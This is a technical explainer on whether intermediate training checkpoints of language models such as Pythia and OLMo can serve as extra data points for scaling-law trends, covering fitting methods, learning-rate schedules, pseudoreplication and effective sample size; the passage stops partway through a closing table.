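# Intermediate training checkpoints as extra data points for trends in AI behavior

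## Training runs, checkpoints and the shortage of models to compare

An intermediate training checkpoint is a copy of an AI model's weights saved before the end of its training. Language model developers routinely save checkpoints, at least to guard against crashes, and a few organizations publish them. Researchers use the published checkpoints to study how a model's abilities, biases and habits of response form over time. A more ambitious use is to treat checkpoints as extra data points for trends across models. For example, someone studying whether larger models flatter their users more has only a handful of comparable models to plot, but each may come with hundreds of checkpoints. Whether these checkpoints can substitute for additional models depends on how training works, what developers have published, and what the trend is meant to predict.

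### What happens in a training run

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training run is one complete training of one model. It starts with random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps. In each step, the training program gives the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

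The usual measure of error is the loss. On a held-out text of $T$ tokens, text that the model does not train on, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Its exponential is the perplexity. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

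The learning rate, $\eta_t$, scales how far the weights move in one step. In simplified form, the update is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t g_t$, where $\theta_t$ is all the weights at step $t$ and $g_t$ is the direction the optimizer has computed. Large updates make fast progress but keep the weights fluctuating, while small ones let them settle, so developers plan a schedule for the learning rate. Nearly all schedules begin with a short warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak, and most end with a decay (or annealing), in which it falls towards zero.

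The older standard shape for the decay is half a cosine wave. After a warm-up of $w$ steps in a run of $S$ steps,

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi (t-w)}{S-w}\right).$$

The formula includes the planned length $S$, so the learning rate at step 50,000 of a cosine run depends on when the developers intended to stop. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) describes growing interest in a schedule with a warm-up, a long constant phase and a short decay. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept its learning rate constant for about 10 trillion of its 11 trillion training tokens and decayed it only at the end. With this schedule, developers can start a decay from any point in the constant phase, depending on their budget.

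Real schedules are messier than either shape. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the schedules for two models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The learning rate for the 7-billion-parameter model warmed up over 2,000 steps to a peak of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, then followed a cosine planned for 5 trillion tokens. The team stretched the second half of the cosine so that the run could reach 5.93 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they planned the cosine for 5.93 trillion tokens but cut it off at 5.5 trillion.

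A checkpoint saves all of a model's weights at one training step, so anyone can load it and test it like any other model. But the learning rate is still high in the middle of a run, and that alone can make a mid-run checkpoint differ from a final one, saved at the planned end of the schedule.

A training run also depends on its seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Using the same seed does not make a run exactly repeatable. For *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, Ai2 repeated the first 37,000 training steps of an existing model from the same starting weights, and it warns that the new checkpoints are not identical to the old ones because large-scale training is not fully deterministic.

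### Few models, many checkpoints

Trends in AI are usually trends across models. The best-known kind is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss or some other score from the model's size and the amount of training. In the common Chinchilla form,

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other five quantities are estimated by fitting. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. For behavior, researchers often use a cruder fit, such as a straight line through scores plotted against the logarithm of size.

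A trend line across model sizes needs models that differ in size and little else. Researchers are therefore interested in model suites, which are sets of models of different sizes that one developer trained by one recipe and released together. These suites are small. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the suites in common use and counted four sizes of GPT-2, four of GPT-3, five each of T5 and BLOOM, six of GPT-Neo and nine of OPT. Successive generations of models from one company provide no more data points than that, and their data and methods change along with their size.

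A trend fitted to only a few models has an imprecise slope. For a line through scores with scatter $\sigma$ at positions $x_i = \log N_i$, the standard error of the slope is $\sigma / \sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$. Five models leave only three degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors to either side of the estimate. A behavior has to change a good deal with size before that interval excludes zero. Replacing each model with 154 checkpoints would multiply the sum under the root by 154 and shrink the standard error by a factor of about 12 if the checkpoints were independent observations, but successive checkpoints of one model are closely related.

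*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 780 checkpoints for social bias, 275 of which come from three models, the 1-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. The paper mostly studies how bias develops during training, and these counts are reasonable for that purpose. For studying the effect of model size, however, the 275 OLMo 2 checkpoints provide only three sizes to compare.

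The straightforward way to get more data points is to train more models, and this has been done for small models. *Meta Models* (2026) draws on Delphi, a suite of 88 runs under a single recipe. The 81 runs available for fitting used between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The other seven served as a test of extrapolation. Three used $10^{21}$ operations, three used $10^{22}$, and only one used $10^{23}$, even though the project was built to provide more models to compare.

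### What developers have published

Most open models come as final weights only. In April 2026, *Learning is Forgetting* still called intermediate checkpoints from pretraining "relatively rare". Storage is one likely reason. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so a thousand copies take 14 terabytes.

The standard resource is Pythia, a set of models from the research group EleutherAI that Biderman and colleagues designed for this kind of study. Every model has 154 public checkpoints: one at step 0, before any training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run covers roughly 300 billion. All sizes trained on the same data in the same order, so at step 20,000 the smallest and largest models have processed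 exactly the same text. The 2023 release had eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each in two versions, one trained on the full text collection and one on a copy without near-duplicates. Later additions of 14 and 31 million parameters brought the total to ten sizes. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained the five smallest sizes nine more times each with new seeds, which added about 7,000 checkpoints.

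Pythia is a well-controlled experiment, but size is not quite the only thing that varies. The peak learning rate falls from $10 \times 10^{-4}$ at 70 million parameters to $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ at 12 billion. Every model is trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the 14-million-parameter model gets about 21,000 tokens per parameter, while the 12-billion-parameter model gets 25. Pythia is also old by the standards of the field, and current open models are trained on ten to fifty times as much data.

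Ai2's OLMo series covers newer models. Ai2 released more than 500 checkpoints, at intervals of 1,000 steps, for the first *OLMo* models (2024), which had 1 and 7 billion parameters. OLMo 2 followed in four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In its code repository, Ai2 offers OLMo 2 checkpoints "at minimum every 1000 training steps", but the gaps are sometimes wider. In *Stage clarifications*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called Neelectric listed seven apparently missing steps and several extra ones for the 7-billion model, and Ai2 replied that there was no strict 1,000-step rule. For the 1-billion model, Yahia and colleagues found only six checkpoints before step 30,000 in the main run. The partial rerun covers that gap, with small discrepancies.

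After the main pretraining, OLMo 2 models go through a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality text, now usually called mid-training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ai2 started three mid-training runs from one checkpoint, gave each different data, and averaged the resulting weights. The released model is therefore not the last point on any single training path, which complicates drawing a curve through the checkpoints.

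Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and goes through three stages before any training as an assistant: the main pretraining, 100 billion tokens of mid-training, and 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Ettinger and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the 7-billion model has one about every 4 billion tokens. The checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) shows the main stage ending at step 1,413,814, so that stage alone should have about 1,400 checkpoints. The latest language model in the series appears to be Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 released in March 2026. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)*, it also has checkpoints from all three stages, and its learning rate follows a plain cosine schedule. Three quarters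 of its layers use a recurrent mechanism in place of attention, so it adds a different kind of model to the series rather than another size.

Researchers also regularly use three single runs from other developers: SmolLM3 from the company Hugging Face, the Swiss model Apertus, and Amber from the open-science project LLM360. The choice narrows quickly when a study needs checkpoints from a specific part of training. For *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) needed several checkpoints around step 1,000. They considered nine series besides Pythia and OLMo 2 and used none of the nine. Olmo 3 has 1,400 checkpoints, but none between step 0 and step 1,000.

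| Series | Parameters | Tokens in main training | Public checkpoints | Source for the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion, ten sizes | 0.3 trillion | 154 per model | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 2.5 to 3 trillion | 500+, every 1,000 steps | *OLMo* |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4 to 6 trillion | mostly every 1,000 steps, with gaps | Neelectric |
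| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.9 and 5.5 trillion | about every 4 billion tokens (7 billion) | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | about every 94 billion tokens | He and colleagues |
| Apertus | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about every 210 billion tokens | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
| Amber | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 360 | He and colleagues |

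Some checkpoints in the table don't yield usable measurements of behavior. Yahia and colleagues wanted to include a question-answering test of bias, but early checkpoints often failed to produce any valid answer, even with five worked examples in the prompt. Behavior that appears only in conversation is even harder to measure, because most of these checkpoints predate the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

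### Three questions for one dataset

A researcher who has scored every Pythia checkpoint for some behavior can use the scores to answer three different questions. Much confusion comes from answering one of them and reporting the result as an answer to another.

**How did this run develop?** Checkpoints are direct evidence here because the question is about the run itself, so nothing needs extrapolating, but they can still be misinterpreted. A study by He and colleagues examined the internal state of Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model at step 1,000 for the words "The keys to the cabinet". The state favors the wrong verb, "is", when decoded with that checkpoint's own output layer, but favors "are" when decoded with the final checkpoint's output layer. A researcher who uses the model's answers to date when it learned grammar may instead be dating when the output layer began to decode the internal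 state correctly.

Developers deciding whether an expensive run is worth finishing need to predict where it will end. They only have to extrapolate along one path, with the model, data and seed all fixed, but the prediction can still be wrong. In the repeated Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, accuracy on several multiple-choice tests rose after step 1,000 and then fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every model size except the largest, 410 million parameters. Extending the curve from step 10,000 would have missed the fall. Individual answers were also unsettled. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, their agreement with the same model's final answers was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

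**How will a different or larger model behave?** People usually want a trend in AI behavior to answer this question, above all when the behavior is a safety concern and the larger model does not exist yet. It is by far the hardest of the three questions because, in the scaling law above, $N$ never changes within one run, so $E + A/N^{\alpha}$ is a single constant. A thousand checkpoints can determine that constant, along with $B$ and $\beta$ (leaving aside the effect of the schedule), but not how much of the constant would disappear in a bigger model. Separating $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ takes at least three model sizes, and more to check the fit, no matter how many checkpoints each size has. The only way to avoid this requirement is to assume that more training changes a model in the same way as more parameters do.

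*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that Pythia models of very different sizes tend to learn some simple tasks after similar numbers of tokens. But on one of the paper's four tasks, working out who receives the drink in a sentence about John and Mary, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion had learning curves more like that of the 160-million model. Biderman and colleagues found a sharper difference between sizes when they tested whether models do better on questions whose key terms appear more often in the training data. After step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, this correlation appeared in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more. It stayed largely absent in the smaller models to the end of training, so even all 154 checkpoints of each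 smaller model would have given little hint of it.

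## Fitting a scaling law through checkpoints, and how well it predicts

Checkpoints cannot replace missing model sizes, but they may improve a fit that already has several sizes. Most scaling-law studies left checkpoints out because the learning rate is still high in the middle of a run, so a checkpoint's loss tends to be worse than that of a finished model trained on the same amount of text. To measure the effect of training data, researchers instead trained a separate model for every token count and recorded only its final loss.

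Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) tested whether that expense is necessary. Their paper, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (ICML 2025), recommends fitting scaling laws to the whole training curve.

### Every checkpoint as a model

The procedure treats each checkpoint as a separate model. A billion-parameter Pythia model saved after 100 billion tokens becomes a data point with $N = 10^9$ and $D = 10^{11}$, just as if someone had planned a run of 100 billion tokens and finished it. The fit uses the five-parameter Chinchilla law. Within a family, meaning a set of models that differ only in size and amount of training, Choshen and colleagues set aside the largest model with all its checkpoints. They then chose $E$, $A$, $\alpha$, $B$ and $\beta$ to minimize the squared errors over all the remaining checkpoints $j$,

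$$\sum_{j}\left(L_j - E - \frac{A}{N_j^{\alpha}} - \frac{B}{D_j^{\beta}}\right)^2 ,$$

with a standard least-squares routine. They required at least three models per family. With exactly three sizes, only two remain for the fit, which is too few to separate $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$.

The largest model provides the test. Loss fluctuates from step to step, so the comparison covers the checkpoints from the last 30% of its run and not just the final one. For each of these $n$ checkpoints the law gives a predicted loss $\hat{L}_j$, and the score is the mean absolute relative error,

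$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{|L_j-\hat{L}_j|}{L_j}.$$

Small models' checkpoints can help predict a large model because the law adds the size term and the token term, so every size has the same learning curve, shifted up or down. For example, going from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a 100-million-parameter model as for a 10-billion-parameter one. If real models roughly follow this pattern, the small models' checkpoints can determine the shape of the curve, and the differences between sizes determine how far to shift it.

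The team collected training records of 485 models in more than 40 families, covering 1.9 million training steps with a measured loss or perplexity. Pythia was the largest set, and others included Meta's OPT, OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. Some developers supplied records privately, and if a paper's models were unreleased, the team read the losses off its figures. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to this data.

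### How close the predictions came

To judge the errors, Choshen and colleagues looked for the smallest difference in loss that practitioners care about. They found no widely adopted change to model training that had improved loss by less than 4%, and rerunning the same training with a new seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Their scaling laws typically reached an error of about 4% at best. At a loss of 2, a 4% error is 0.08, the difference between a perplexity of 7.4 and 8.0.

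A crude baseline, which guesses that the largest model will do no better than the best smaller one, is wrong by 18% on average. The paper suggests that even a scaling law with an error of 20% can distinguish between many design choices, but such a law predicts no better than this baseline.

Fits to whole training curves usually gave better estimates than fits to only the last part of each run, though the advantage varied. Results from the GPT-3 family alone might suggest using all the data. Fits to the end of training alone were rarely the best, and some produced no scaling law.

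The main checkpoints worth leaving out are those from the very beginning of training. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, the error was above 15% with all checkpoints and fell to between 4% and 10% without those from the first 10 billion tokens. Leaving out fewer gave noisier results in preliminary trials, and leaving out more made little difference. Pythia models reach 10 billion tokens after about 4,770 steps, so this cutoff removes 15 of the 154 checkpoints, including all eleven from steps 0 to 512.

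Choshen and colleagues attribute the problem to noise, since early loss curves often contain spikes and temporary increases. The formula is probably also a cause. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary, so with 50,000 possible tokens its loss is about $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. But $B/D^{\beta}$ grows without limit as $D$ approaches zero, so the law can't level off at 10.8. Least squares penalizes large errors heavily, so a few early checkpoints can distort the rest of the curve.

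Developers can also use the method within a single run, to predict how it will end from its early checkpoints. Reliable estimates required up to about 30% of the run, or about 90 billion of the 300 billion tokens used to train a Pythia model.

Predicting a larger model from a single smaller one requires outside information about the effect of size. Choshen and colleagues took the values that describe this effect, $A$ and $\alpha$, from an earlier study of other models and fitted the remaining parameters to one model's checkpoints. The checkpoints could only help as far as these borrowed values suited the new models. For OLMo, the 1-billion-parameter model's checkpoints predicted the 7-billion model's loss to within 1%. For OPT, the predictions were much worse. Those for the 175-billion model were off by 37% using the 8.7-billion model's checkpoints, 25% using the 13-billion model's, and 15%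 using the 30-billion model's.

When every fit used whole curves, adding models still generally reduced the error, even if the added models were small, and the paper calls five models "a safe bet". This is probably the paper's most important result for someone hoping to replace models with checkpoints. If each checkpoint contributed as much as a new model, adding a fifth model to a family with hundreds of checkpoints would help little.

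A single odd run could also spoil a fit. Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model seems to have done this, and adding more of its checkpoints would not have helped, since they all come from the same run. Choshen and colleagues tried to detect such models by leaving out each size in turn and predicting it from the others, but the method worked poorly. In 58% of cases, removing the size that was hardest to predict gave a worse prediction for the real target than removing any other size.

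### The schedule and the form of the law

The five-parameter law does not include the learning rate. Choshen and colleagues note in their introduction that training procedures are typically sensitive to the full length of a run. They later acknowledge that they treated the effect of the learning-rate schedule as negligible in their experiments, and suggest this could explain why early checkpoints fit badly.

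Their predictions can be accurate even if the effect is not negligible. In a family like Pythia, every size follows the same shape of learning-rate schedule over the same number of steps. If the falling learning rate lowers the loss late in each run, the fit attributes that improvement to the extra tokens and makes $B/D^{\beta}$ steeper. The largest model's learning rate falls at the same point in its run, so this error has little effect on the prediction for that model. The error would matter if someone used the fitted $\beta$ to predict the benefit of a longer run, or applied the law to a model with another schedule. Newer laws include the schedule explicitly.

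The additive form is another source of error, and adding checkpoints does not remove it. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several laws to training runs that used less compute, then tested them on 112 runs that used more. The additive law was off by an average of 3.47% for runs in the middle third by tokens per parameter. A law in which the benefit of extra tokens depends on the model's size had an error of 0.60% over all 112 runs, while the additive law's error was 3.9 times as large. Learning curves for models of different sizes are evidently not quite parallel, so thousands of checkpoints from small models could determine those models' curve very precisely and still give the wrong curve for a large model.

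### Why a later survey found the benefit unreliable

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 29 explained which checkpoints they had evaluated. The Chinchilla study, for example, used the last 15% of each run. To see how much such choices matter, they fitted the same law in five ways:

- with final checkpoints only
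- with all checkpoints
- without the first 10% of each run
- without the first 20%
- without the first 50%

They did this for their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and for an earlier collection of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Including intermediate checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable and brought them closer to the published Chinchilla law, but "the effect is unreliable and is dependent on other decisions", such as how the fitting algorithm starts.

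The two papers measured success differently, which may account for much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues judged a law by comparing it with published ones and did not measure its error on a larger, held-out model. Comparison with published laws is a weak test of accuracy because all five fitted parameters often differ dramatically between families, as Choshen and colleagues found. A correct law for one family therefore need not resemble the Chinchilla law, and a fit that moves away from the Chinchilla law could predict its own family better.

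Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so with final checkpoints alone, $D$ has only one value. $B/D^{\beta}$ is then a constant that no fit can separate from $E$, and the five-parameter problem has no unique solution. Earlier checkpoints provide other values of $D$. Li and colleagues, by contrast, trained most model sizes for many different lengths. Their 50-million-parameter model, for instance, was trained for eleven different lengths, from 250 to 16,000 steps. Their final checkpoints alone could therefore show the effect of more data, so intermediate checkpoints had less to add.

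Those separate runs also produce conflicting data points, which a family with one run per size does not have. After 1,000 steps, the 50-million-parameter model's learning rate has fallen to 10% of its peak in the run planned for 1,000 steps, but is still at about 99% in the run planned for 16,000. The law has to predict the same loss for both checkpoints because $N$ and $D$ are the same, so a fit to all checkpoints has to compromise between their losses.

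Most of the runs were also very short. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, each step used about 1.05 million tokens, and only 5 of the 74 combinations of model size and run length get past 10 billion tokens. The rule that helped with OPT and Pythia would have discarded every checkpoint from the other 69. Removing a percentage of each run instead can leave part of the warm-up in the data. The learning rate takes 50 steps to warm up, so cutting the first 10% of a 100-step run leaves 40 of those steps.

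Neither paper tested these explanations, but if they are right, the favorable result is the more relevant one for Pythia and OLMo, which have one long run for most sizes. A researcher with many short runs of varying length may need only the final checkpoints. The rule of dropping checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens is also meant for long runs and for loss, and neither paper shows where the uninformative phase ends for other scores.

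Li and colleagues did find one fairly consistent benefit of including all checkpoints. When they repeated their other comparisons this way, the fitted laws often varied less with the remaining choices. This makes a result easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show that the law is correct.

### Error bars

A better prediction does not show that the error bars around it are right. Suppose a researcher fits a law to the final losses of ten models, then copies each row of the data a hundred times and fits it again. The least-squares curve and its prediction for a larger model stay the same, but the usual standard error, now computed from a thousand observations, is roughly ten times smaller. The prediction error is the same for both fits, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

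Checkpoints are more informative than copies of one model because they show how loss changes with training tokens, but they don't count as new models. The curve's predictive accuracy does not determine the checkpoints' effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations they are worth.

To test the error bars, a researcher would need to calculate a 95% interval for the largest model in each family and count how often the actual loss falls inside. If the intervals are accurate, about 38 out of 40 families should pass. The mean absolute relative error doesn't measure this, and, as Choshen and colleagues note, it doesn't distinguish predictions that are too high from those that are too low. Forty predictions that all miss by 4% in the same direction would get the same score as forty that miss by 4% in random directions, but only the first set would suggest a consistent bias,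 which matters when estimating a trend.

### From loss to other scores

The dataset of Choshen and colleagues includes benchmark results for some models, but they predict only loss in their experiments. Loss is unusually convenient to predict because training reduces it directly, it is averaged over very many tokens, and it falls mostly smoothly after the early phase. A score for some behavior may have none of these properties. In the repeated Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, accuracy on several tests rose and then fell. A term like $B/D^{\beta}$ can only change in one direction as $D$ grows, so the law could not describe that rise and fall, however many checkpoints it was fitted to.

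Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used checkpoints for some purposes but not for others. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 text collections, 14 sizes and three seeds, to learn how well small models show which text will produce the best large one. One of their methods predicts benchmark accuracy in two steps. It first predicts loss from compute, then converts loss $L$ to accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

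$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b .$$

They used only fully trained models to fit loss against compute, because accounting for the learning-rate schedule would have required more parameters and more runs. They then used all checkpoints to fit accuracy against loss. This makes sense if a high learning rate worsens loss and accuracy together, so that a mid-run checkpoint still lies on the same curve. That is plausible for multiple-choice science questions, but there is less reason to expect it for flattery or bias, which could change while the loss stays the same.

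Checkpoints worked well for a simpler task. Magnusson and colleagues used models of one smaller size to predict how the 25 text collections would rank by accuracy at 1 billion parameters. Partly trained models ranked the collections as well as finished models trained with the same compute. Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairwise comparisons right, and none of eight scaling-law methods gave better decisions for the same compute. A ranking is easier to get right than a trend. All the models compared at one checkpoint have the same size and learning rate, so a distortion that affects them equally doesn't change their order.

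Even for rankings, success depended heavily on the test. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, could be predicted with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints from the target runs themselves did better than a trivial guess. The scoring method also mattered. On two programming tests, small models were useless as predictors when scored by the share of correct answers, but they ranked about 80% of pairs correctly when scored by the probability they gave to the correct answer.

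An appendix to *Meta Models* uses the same suite to predict accuracy on ten benchmarks for models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters. An earlier version relied on evaluations from the end of each smaller run, but the available scores for the 750-million-parameter models came from 41% of the way through training. The revised version adds intermediate checkpoints so that the predictor also has examples from comparable points in training. After trial predictions on smaller models, the team chose to use at most eight checkpoints per run, rather than 32 or all of them, which gave 4,975 data points from 680 runs. A few well-spaced checkpoints seem to have been enough, at least for this task.

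The most accurate forecasts now come from fits that combine checkpoints from models of several sizes under strict conditions. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted a common curve shape to models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters and predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its run to within 0.5%. They also forecast the loss of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, using smaller models from the same series and the first 3 of its 95 checkpoints. The average error on the other 92 was 0.34%. For this forecast, they took the final loss from a law Microsoft had already published and used the checkpoints only for the shape of the curve.

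These results depend on training models of every size with the same number of tokens per parameter and the same schedule shape. The Pythia models don't meet the first condition because they were all trained on the same number of tokens, regardless of size. Bu and colleagues also found common curve shapes for some benchmark scores, including accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a short description. They did not test sycophancy, bias or any other safety-relevant behavior.

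## Why checkpoints from one run are not independent observations

The amount of evidence a checkpoint adds to its run depends on why its score is above or below the trend, and on whether the next checkpoint's score is there for the same reason.

### Four parts of a score

Suppose a researcher measures how often models flatter their users, at many checkpoints of several runs. The score of run $i$ at checkpoint $j$ has four parts:

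$$y_{ij} = f(N_i, D_{ij}) + u_i + v_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

The trend, $f$, is the average score of all the models one could train with $N_i$ weights and $D_{ij}$ tokens. The run's own deviation, $u_i$, is the same at all of its checkpoints. The passing deviation, $v_{ij}$, is similar at neighboring checkpoints but fades over longer stretches of training. The last part, $e_{ij}$, is test-sampling error, which arises because a test has a limited number of questions.

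A run's own deviation may come from its starting weights, its training data and the order of that data, or its recipe, including the architecture and learning-rate schedule. All of the run's checkpoints share these. If the starting weights raise the rate of flattery by three percentage points throughout training, every checkpoint is three points too high, and so is their average.

Some deviations are temporary. They can come from the latest batches of text, which probably influence a checkpoint more than older batches do, or from a high learning rate, which keeps the weights fluctuating. But a checkpoint saved 1,000 steps later still has much the same weights, so it shares some of the deviation.

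For a score that counts right and wrong answers, the standard error from test sampling is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/q}$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $q$ is the number of questions. At 60% accuracy on 1,000 questions, it is about 1.5 percentage points. Researchers use the same questions at every checkpoint, so these errors don't average out as they would with fresh questions. If a test has too many prompts that invite flattery, the score is skewed at every checkpoint and in every run, and adding more of either doesn't correct the error. However, reusing the questions also means that much of this error cancels out when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from another's.

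Papers often report only test-sampling error, although a run can deviate from the average run by more than that. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. On a 1,000-question test, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Test sampling alone implied an error of ±3.4 points. The spread between seeds was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they had already built five more training collections to fix a problem that may have been noise. This was a short fine-tuning of an existing model, so the numbers don't carry over to pretraining, and three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. One of the three also seems to have collapsed on the logic questions. Still, a longer test would probably have measured each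 model more precisely without bringing their scores much closer together.

A single run contains no information about the size of $u_i$. A curve fitted to the run's scores passes through the middle of them, wherever they lie, so the scatter around the curve reflects only temporary deviations and test-sampling error. The run's scores can therefore follow a smooth curve that is far from the trend.

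### Pseudo-replication

Ecologists have the same problem when they take repeated samples from one field or lake. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) named it pseudoreplication. It means running a statistical test for a treatment's effect when only one unit was treated and then sampled repeatedly, or when the replicates are not independent.

In one of the paper's examples, an ecologist tests whether maple leaves in a lake rot faster at a depth of 1 meter than at 10 meters by placing eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags is valid, but it only tests whether the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

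In another example, a field has 52 beetles per square meter in one half and 50 in the other, and an experimenter sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. With three samples from each half, a standard test at the 5% level finds a "significant" effect of the herbicide 6% of the time. The rate rises to 16% with 30 samples per half and 88% with 300. If the experimenter instead divides the field into small plots and randomly picks which ones to spray, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

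The test correctly finds a difference between the two halves, and more samples make that difference easier to detect. The mistake is to attribute it to the herbicide. It would be the same mistake to attribute a difference between 300 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter run and 300 of one 7-billion-parameter run to model size. Any two runs differ somewhat, so with enough checkpoints, a test that treats the checkpoints as independent will almost always find a difference, whether or not size caused it.

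Checkpoints most closely resemble what Hurlbert called temporal pseudo-replication, in which repeated samples come from one unit on successive dates. Such samples are "so obviously going to be correlated" that the risk of a spurious effect is very high. Measuring one unit many times is fine and gives a more precise value for that unit, but counting the dates as separate units is an error. Some form of pseudo-replication was common, appearing in 27% of 176 field experiments and 48% of those that used statistical tests.

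Schank and Koehnle criticize the concept in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, objecting that few methodological doctrines have had so much influence with so little critical analysis. In a later reply to other critics, Hurlbert pointed out that some experiments without replicated treatments do allow valid tests. Schank and Koehnle's objection has some force if reviewers apply the label mechanically, because the right unit depends on the claim. A claim about how one particular run developed doesn't require replicate runs.

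A claim about a broader group of models needs independent observations from across that group. Hurlbert traced many cases of pseudoreplication, or treating dependent measurements as independent, to samples drawn from a narrower range than the hypothesis covers. The ten sizes of Pythia share their data, its order and most of their training recipe, so a trend across them is good evidence about models trained in a similar way. But the whole suite may count as only one independent observation about language models in general, even though it has well over a thousand checkpoints.

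### How many observations a set of checkpoints is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of dependence, because they often interview several people in one household or one village. Take $m$ checkpoints from each run, and suppose that each score deviates from the trend with variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two deviations from the same run have correlation $r$. The mean of one run's deviations then has variance

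$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)r\right].$$

If the scores were independent, the variance of their mean would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor $1+(m-1)r$ is the design effect, which Lynn and Gabler trace to a 1965 book by the statistician Leslie Kish. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect.

For example, five runs with 20 checkpoints each provide 100 scores. If $r = 0.8$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.8 = 16.2$, and the 100 scores are equivalent to $100/16.2$, or about 6, independent observations. As the number of checkpoints per run grows, the effective sample size approaches $5/0.8 = 6.25$ but never exceeds it, so five runs with any number of checkpoints provide at most about as much information as six runs with one checkpoint each.

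The value 0.8 is only an illustration. If passing deviations and test-sampling errors are unrelated from one checkpoint to the next, $r$ is the share of the variance that comes from the runs' own deviations,

$$r = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

A value of 0.8 means that the typical run-level deviation is twice the typical deviation from the other two sources combined. The following table gives the effective sample size of five runs for this value and two smaller ones.

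| Correlation within a run, $r$ | Run's own deviation compared with the rest | 1 checkpoint per run | 20 per run | 154 per run | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | half as large | 5 | 20.8 | 24.4 | 25 |
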